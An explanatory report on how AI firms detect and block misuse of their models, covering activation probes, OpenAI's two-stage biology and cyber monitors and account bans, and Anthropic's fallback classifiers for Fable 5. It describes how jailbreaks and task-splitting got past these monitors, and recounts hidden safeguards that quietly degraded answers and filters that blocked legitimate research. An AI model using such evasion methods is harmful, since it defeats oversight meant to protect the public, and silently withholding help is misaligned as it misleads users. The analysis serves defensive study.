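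An attack of this kind needs many attempts, and the classifier will presumably flag a lot of the early ones. Account-level detection therefore has a chance of catching the attacker while they are still searching for a working jailbreak, but probably much less chance of catching someone who copies the finished one.

### Probes at two other companies

Google DeepMind independently found that probes can greatly reduce the cost of screening. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also from January 2026, describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They classify only the prompt, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small Google model.

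Very long prompts were the hardest to screen. Some test prompts contained close to a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere among them. A basic probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because a few harmful tokens hardly changed the average. Using the highest score instead catches the attack, but any harmless token can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this type wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

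The probe that Google selected for further tests computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest, which is similar to Anthropic's smoothing. Although Google had trained this probe only on shorter prompts, it missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Another probe, trained directly on long prompts, missed 1.3% but cost 22 times as much to train.

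On the other tests, the selected probe did better than a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in some cases and much worse in others:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short, plain attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
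| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Like Anthropic, Google got the best results by combining the two. In its cascade, the probe allows a prompt that scores below a lower threshold, flags one that scores above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Gemini. Google judged each system by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, a cascade could slightly outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the saving would be worthwhile even if the two were equally accurate.

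Google's false positive rates are much higher than Anthropic's 0.05%. On 10 million ordinary coding prompts, a rate of 0.7% would produce 70,000 false alarms. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Google deliberately tested its probes on traffic unlike their training data, and because cybersecurity is a harder subject to filter.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate the model's internal activations. Google's results cast some doubt on this. The probe missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten, and Google acknowledges that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google still deployed probes in Gemini. Anthropic began using them against cyber misuse with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

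More recent work suggests that probes can still be improved. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but it keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so each score can depend on the whole conversation so far. The researchers adapted Anthropic's weighted loss and labelled each request, action or explanation separately instead of labelling the whole conversation. This trains the probe to locate the harm and lets the score fall again if the model refuses.

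The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test on AI agents, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running it on one extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 users at once. But the researchers allowed it to flag up to 5% of harmless agent runs in their validation data. They chose these runs to be difficult, so the rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, though they don't report that rate.

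Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that outside testers had developed against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted every attack the probe flagged by the end of the answer as blocked. The attackers had no chance to respond to the probe in this replay. A real service would also have to stop the answer before its harmful part reached the user.

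## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor and account bans

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, but its first stage checks whether content is about biology, not whether it is harmful. The company introduced the system in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for any model with "High" biological capability, which means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It did the same for GPT-5 in August.

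Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need the model's help for weeks or months (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It therefore blocks individual answers and also bans people who keep asking for them.

### How the two stages work

A fast classifier picks out text about biology, and a reasoning model then checks it against a written policy. The policy has three main categories. *Weaponisation* covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. *High-risk dual use* covers help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is to make a vaccine. *Low-risk dual use* covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable laboratory work.

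If a student asks how vaccines produce immunity, the first stage escalates the question because it concerns biology. The reasoning model then puts the answer in the low-risk category, and the student receives it. If a researcher asks for detailed help growing a virus for a vaccine, the reasoning model should put the answer in the high-risk category, which the system blocks unless the researcher's organisation belongs to OpenAI's programme for verified users.

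The monitor checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer. Because the agent shows summaries of its reasoning as it works, a user may briefly see forbidden material in one before the system blocks the answer. OpenAI considers these glimpses unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

### Recall and precision

OpenAI published results for each stage at launch. *Recall* is another name for the catch rate.

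| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topical classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation and high-risk dual use, among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two rows come from different kinds of tests. OpenAI tested the topical classifier on text that resembled ordinary traffic, with automatically generated labels, and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology-related text. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples labelled by biology experts, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but that probably understates how much ordinary misuse the system would catch.

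The reasoning monitor's precision also depends on the test set. If half the examples were harmful, a precision of 64.7% would mean the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. This false-positive rate should be far lower on real traffic, where most biology questions are far from borderline. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous exchanges.

Even with perfect precision, the monitor could still block legitimate users. If it blocks a vaccine researcher's request for high-risk help, the test counts that as a correct flag, because the policy forbids answering such requests whatever their purpose. The precision figure therefore measures how well the monitor follows the policy, without accounting for the legitimate work that the policy blocks.

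### Filtering by subject

OpenAI's first stage only has to recognise biology, which is much simpler than recognising an attack. A cover story may persuade the main model that a request is innocent, but the request is still about biology and goes to the second stage. If OpenAI changes what its policy allows, it should also need to update only the second stage. Anthropic's probe instead estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and some commercial filters look for the form of a jailbreak. Both approaches depend on examples of harmful requests or known attacks, and attackers can invent new ones.

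An attacker has to disguise the subject in both the question and the answer to get past a topical filter. This is harder than inventing a good reason for asking, but it is possible, since disguised answers were one of the two kinds of attack that worked on Anthropic's separate filters.

The drawback is that the expensive second stage also has to check harmless biology exchanges, such as students' homework questions. This matters more when the subject is common. Suppose that 1% of exchanges on the service with 10 million a day concern biology, and that the published recall and precision hold. The first stage would escalate about 130,000 exchanges, including 34,000 that have nothing to do with biology, to find at most 100 harmful ones. The escalated exchanges would be only 1.3% of traffic, less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated in its trial. On a coding service where 30% of exchanges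 concern security, a topical filter for cybersecurity would escalate around 30% of traffic and save much less.

### The share of compute

Safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches, which is one public indication of how much compute this kind of checking takes. Anthropic's probe and second-stage classifier would add only about 1% to the main model's compute.

OpenAI's figure is the highest it saw and covers reasoning about safety in general, while Anthropic's covers only CBRN weapons on one model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes use 16 times less compute.

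Biology alone probably accounts for little of the 16%. If the reasoning model used as much compute on each escalated exchange as the main model did, checking 1.3% of traffic would add 1.3% to the main model's compute. Checking the message, the tool calls and the answer separately could make that figure several times higher. A company can therefore use a fairly compute-heavy second stage for a rare subject, but the same design takes a lot of compute if it covers common subjects or all traffic.

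OpenAI's spending has probably grown since then. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a separate monitor that checks whether the model is acting outside the user's instructions. It covers nearly all of Astra's tool use, at what the company calls a "significant compute cost". The monitor isn't meant to stop misuse, but it draws on the same budget.

### What outside testers found in 2025

Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates attacked an early version of the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk, and 25 were reports that the model had been too cautious with safe questions. OpenAI says that, before launch, it either fixed the weakness behind each of these 16 submissions or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

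FAR AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

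The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found more serious problems. Its four rounds of testing began on o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. It found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the policy text, so an outsider would have needed longer to find the same weaknesses. OpenAI also gave access to UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but did not report a separate count of CAISI's findings.

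OpenAI also tested whether less skilled users could get dangerous help. It hired people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them one-hour quizzes about two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without, and on the other it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects, and an hour is far shorter than the months of work in its threat model.

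### Cybersecurity and the GPT-6 models

OpenAI later applied the same design to cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, which built on those for its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. For GPT-5.5, a topical classifier found exchanges about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard then judged them. The system blocked some dual-use work, such as large-scale searches for software flaws, unless the user belonged to a programme for verified defenders.

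With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do. On the two larger models, Sol and Terra, these work alongside the older topical classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the exchange to the reasoning model. For higher-risk uses, the new classifiers can also pause a streamed answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes, so a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it.

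OpenAI published the recall of the whole GPT-5.6 system on a set of difficult examples, but no precision:

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts an exchange as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, checking both helps in biology but adds very little in cybersecurity. If the two checks made independent mistakes, the system would miss about 5% of the harmful cyber exchanges. It missed 19.4%, because most of the exchanges that got past one check also got past the other.

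Outside tests of the cyber safeguards were also less encouraging. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards but acknowledges a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. In biology, expert testers got past the same model's training, but the reasoning monitor caught the most serious jailbreaks.

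UK AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact and worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers again had inside information, this time including live feedback on the classifiers' decisions, and they presumably didn't risk losing their accounts.

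OpenAI kept the two-stage monitor for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Four private firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden cyber work while leaving the model capable of doing it. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI rates Astra's reasoning monitor about as good as GPT-5.5's, so much of the improvement probably comes from the model's own training.

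That training has changed the monitor's role in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on its monitor to stop high-risk biology jailbreaks written to beat earlier models. On one set of these, it refused only 5.8% without the monitor, compared with 97.3% for Astra.

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra on biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. SecureBio's view of what the model should refuse may differ from OpenAI's policy, and some of the answers that got through may have been fairly harmless. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the safeguards that OpenAI developed for the GPT-5.6 models.

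### From a blocked answer to a ban

OpenAI also uses blocked exchanges as evidence about the account. When an account reaches a certain risk level in the monitoring system, OpenAI may review it with further automated tools and, in some cases, human staff. The review covers the overall pattern, including signs of malicious intent and repeated requests that become more dangerous. In biology, the reviewers have included experts on biological threats.

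The company can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for verified access, remove access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. In extreme cases it may notify the police. With Astra, the company can also adjust the refusal boundary to rule out most dual-use cyber work for high-risk accounts, and give its monitors more context.

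OpenAI tested this process by running two days of its biology testers' traffic through it. The process sent every tester active in those two days to human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test was easy because the testers' job was to attack the system, and it doesn't show whether the process would catch someone who sent a few suspicious messages a week, or how many innocent biologists it would send to review.

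The threat of a ban matters most while an attacker is still looking for a jailbreak. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of finding one that works and a chance *d* of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is

P = s / (s + d)

If *s* is 0.1% and *d* is 10%, *P* is about 1%. Without bans, the attacker could stay on one account and would succeed after 1,000 attempts on average. Bans don't change that average, but the attacker would use up about 100 accounts along the way. Trying thousands of variants would therefore require a steady supply of new identities.

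Failed attempts also help OpenAI, which looks for new jailbreaks in its biology traffic and can fix a weakness before the attacker has made much use of it. This further protects against misuse that takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so someone who needs a new jailbreak for each turn is likely to be flagged many times.

Bans are also a blunt response to dual-use work. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work. This risk grows as the monitors block more activity. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but it doesn't say how much of that activity was actually harmful.

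### New, stolen and shared accounts

In the example above, the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to open 100 accounts. If each one takes a minute and an email address, the attacker loses only an afternoon. Identity or payment checks could make the search impractical. OpenAI says it has measures to stop banned users from returning, but it doesn't describe them or say how often they work.

A stolen account may be more useful to an attacker than a new one, because it has an innocent history and any ban falls on its owner. Accounts with verified access are particularly attractive targets. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model for Astra and requires stronger account security from individual members of one of its cyber programmes.

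A business that uses OpenAI's programming interface may give thousands of people access to the model through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses label each request with a *safety identifier* that distinguishes one end user from another, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off everyone else.

This depends on the customer's cooperation. In its developer guide to safety checks, OpenAI says that all future GPT-5 requests from a blocked identifier will return an error, and that it currently can't unblock individual identifiers. It tells customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts with them, and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. If a customer sends no identifiers, OpenAI may be unable to tell one person asking 30 dangerous questions from 30 people asking one each, and it can ban only the customer's account.

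## Claude Fable 5: blocking widely and falling back to a weaker model

OpenAI's biology monitor withholds an answer and may count the request against the account. Anthropic chose a gentler response for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it. This inconveniences a user with a harmless request less than a refusal would, so Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false alarms.

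Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model and differ almost entirely in their safeguards. Anthropic released both on the same day. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but only a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted.

### What the classifiers covered at launch

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the user saw a notice.

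The biology filter was by far the broadest. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

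According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of exchanges, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one counts sessions and the other counts exchanges, and Constitutional Classifiers++ covered only CBRN weapons. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags fell independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the Constitutional Classifiers++ rate. On the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, up to 25,000 of the 500,000 daily sessions would switch models, although at most 100 exchanges are harmful.

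One practitioner told SecurityBrief UK that the safeguards caught legitimate security prompts much more often than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate". The 5% was actually the share of all sessions with a fallback, whether or not the flag was right. It was also an average over all users. If one session in ten concerned security or biology and all the fallbacks occurred in those sessions, up to half of them would be affected.

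Another researcher complained that even asking for a code review set off the safeguards, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. But Suiche, who works at the AI security startup Tolmo, thought it made sense to start with strict rules and relax them over time.

The safeguards that cause these interruptions did well in most of the launch tests. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on the company's cyber evaluations, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, so a skilled team with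 more time might well have succeeded.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most dangerous to the most clearly harmless:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
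| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and *penetration testing* is an authorised attempt to break into a system. A person who says a company hired them to get past its login page is asking for help with penetration testing, so Fable 5 should pass the request to Opus even if the claim is true.

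The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic blocks these so that a jailbreak has to mislead the classifier by more to get a dangerous request through. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and the harmful ones start at 70. A jailbreak disguises each request so that it scores 25 points too low. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, the jailbreak works for requests with a true score below 85, which includes some harmful ones. If the classifier blocks everything from 30 upwards, the same jailbreak works only for requests with a true score below 55, none of which are harmful. However, the lower threshold also blocks ordinary requests that score between 30 and 60.

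A wide margin therefore makes small bypasses less serious, and Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch. A wide margin offers less protection against a strong jailbreak. One that lowered scores by 60 points would let through requests with true scores up to 90. A jailbreak may also affect some requests much more than others. If it makes writing an exploit look like routine debugging, it can get a dangerous request through despite the wide margin.

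One boundary was particularly hard to draw. Fable 5 was supposed to help users find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. A classifier can't easily tell which kind a user's code contains before anyone has found the flaw. The boundary also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

### What a fallback costs

The harm that a filter does to legitimate users depends on how many harmless requests it flags and how much each user loses:

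cost to harmless users = harmless requests flagged × average loss per request

If users lose the whole value of an answer when the model refuses and a tenth of it when Opus answers instead, the company can send 50,000 harmless requests to Opus for the same total loss as refusing 5,000. The one-tenth is an invented figure, and the true loss varies a lot between users. Someone who wants a blood test explained may hardly notice the change of model.

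In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the trade by arguing that users were never going to get Mythos without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using Opus 5% of the time was using it all the time. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with broad filters instead of holding it back, but a weaker one for keeping the filters that broad after launch, when Anthropic could narrow them without withdrawing the model. Mowshowitz also wants the fallback rate to drop to 1% and then to 0.1%.

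Fallback withholds only the difference in capability between the two models, which can be substantial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a test of building exploits from known crashes in the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 5, a later Opus model, did so in 52.4%. A model that succeeds half the time could still help an attacker, so the weaker model needs safeguards too. Opus has its own classifiers, which may block the request a second time.

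For some users, fallback is hardly better than refusal. A scientist designing a drug may be paying for Fable because it is better at biology, and the fallback takes that ability away. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development.

One flag can also affect many later answers. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user changes it back, and changing back may trigger the classifier again because the flagged text is still there. If the switch happens at step 3 of a 100-step task, Opus may do the other 97 steps. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a switch.

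Developers who build software on Fable need to know which model will answer. Fallback is off in the programming interface unless the developer sets it up. Without it, a blocked request returns a normal success code with a note that the model stopped, so a program that checks only for errors could miss the block. According to a guide by WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, fallback wasn't available for batch requests at launch, and developers using Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service had to handle it in their own software.

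Setting up fallback doesn't make the results reproducible either. A researcher who tests Fable on 1,000 questions may get some answers from Opus, and would have to record which model wrote each one. With fallback off, those answers would be missing, mostly in biology and security, so the researcher couldn't treat the gaps as random.

As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged users for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers blocked, even if Fable hadn't written anything yet. It did this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At launch prices of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 failed jailbreak attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost the attacker $20, which is unlikely to deter anyone. Attacks that need very long prompts would cost more.

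### Safeguards that users couldn't see

The launch *System Card* also described new limits on Claude's effectiveness for "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic initially applied these limits without telling users when it did so. It was concerned about how much recent models could accelerate their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the companies most willing to break that rule.

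In these cases, Anthropic would modify the request or steer the model to give less help, without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy within two days, after what *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) calls a huge outcry. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

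Anthropic originally reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a fallback notice learns that a disguise has failed, and one who gets a normal answer can infer that it probably worked. A safeguard that gives this feedback has to withstand many attempts, so it usually needs a wider margin and takes longer to build. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker has to work out from the quality of the answer whether the safeguard acted. For code that trains a large model, that could take days of expensive computing. Anthropic therefore thought it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release it sooner and still have very few false positives.

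Critics argue that silent interference makes every answer suspect. An engineer who gets poor code from Fable can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic limited it, even if the classifier has never flagged that engineer. The engineer may spend days looking for a bug that Anthropic's safeguard caused. With a visible fallback, the engineer can at least switch models or complain.

Secrecy also makes a safeguard harder to improve. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks so it can narrow its classifiers, but people can't report a block they don't know about. Outsiders could not check the claim that there were very few false positives.

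Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to limit this kind of work but calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake.

Later evidence suggests that the visible version didn't need an especially wide margin. By September, Anthropic listed model development, along with biology and distillation, among the subjects where its classifiers had the lowest false positive rates. It didn't give the rates or say how often people got past the classifier, so the visible version may have been less effective than the hidden one. But if hiding a safeguard saves only a little time and prevents only a few false positives, those benefits don't justify making users doubt all the other safeguards.

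### The Amazon report and the suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

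*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order barred access by foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

For those 19 days, users had to use Opus or another model for everything. That affected as many sessions as a 5% fallback rate would in more than a year. Compared with a shutdown like this, the disruption from even a very wide margin can look small. A company deciding how widely to block therefore has to consider what a publicised bypass might lead to, as well as the harm the bypass itself could do.

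Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the technique Amazon found. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

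### Rating the Amazon finding

When the government acted, the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. On the public evidence, the Amazon finding looks like this:

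| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Apparently none, since weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several vulnerabilities and one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Unclear |
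| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Unclear, though the report surfaced within three days of launch |

The first axis, capability gain, is enough to settle the rating here, because a jailbreak with zero gain is CJS-0 whatever the other axes show. According to Anthropic, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic therefore described the finding as a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

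The government cited national security, but Sobhan's report gives no further explanation. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that its concern went beyond this one bypass. It could reasonably have worried about what other people would do with the technique. Anthropic compared the models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but the technique may have been able to reach harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but anyone deciding on 12 June had much less evidence than Anthropic had gathered by the end of the month.

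One weakness of the draft scale is that it measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower rating makes sense for a single flaw that people have had years to fix. But as more companies release models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them also counts for less, even if attackers as a group are getting more help.

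Adding up the scores can also produce odd rankings. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a well-known trick that gives an attacker only slight help could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret and difficult technique that produces expert-level attacks on a few targets might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Raters can raise the second score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower the first.

If the Amazon finding was CJS-0, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to block something its own scale rates as harmless. The new classifier may still have been worth adding to get the model back, but it is poor evidence that users became safer.

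### Narrowing the filters

The next large change, a biology classifier released on 7 August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. With comments from experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work.

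Anthropic kept sending requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, because legitimate and dangerous research in these fields can involve the same steps. For example, the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The 85% reduction was in fallbacks, most of which were probably triggered by health questions from the public. A virologist might have seen no improvement. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish catch rates for the old and new versions, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting a smaller margin.

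Anthropic had also changed the fallback model for biology from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A better fallback model makes each remaining false alarm less disruptive for users without any change to the classifier, but it also gives a better model to anyone whose request was rightly flagged.

The cybersecurity restrictions changed next, on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. It lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. A classifier can probably distinguish source code from compiled programs more easily than it can determine whether another model could have found the same flaw. Attackers can use the exemption too, since the source code of much important software is public.

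Test results in the *System Card* support the change. On a set of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found vulnerabilities in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5's 79.4%. It was much better at exploiting them, taking full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Blocking vulnerability searches would therefore withhold little that Opus 5 doesn't already offer, while blocking exploit development withholds the ability in which Mythos 5.1 is much stronger.

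Under the new rule, most of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June may also have been open to everyone by September, though not the exploit. That depends on whether the researchers had worked from source code, which Anthropic didn't specify.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has a wider cyber safety margin, because the model is more capable, but produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become more accurate and now protects a smaller area. Some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did.

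Anthropic had already lost some goodwill over the interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user, but a customer who can't predict when the model will change may still prefer a competitor.

Anthropic kept the basic arrangement for Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply for verified access. Anthropic has also extended fallback to its Opus models, so a flagged cyber request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may go to Opus 4.8.

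## The 2025 espionage campaign: misuse found at the level of accounts

Refusals, blocks and fallbacks all depend on recognising a harmful request when it arrives. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. The group had got past these safeguards by dividing its attacks into small jobs that each looked like ordinary security work. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

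### What the attackers did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the attacks succeeded.

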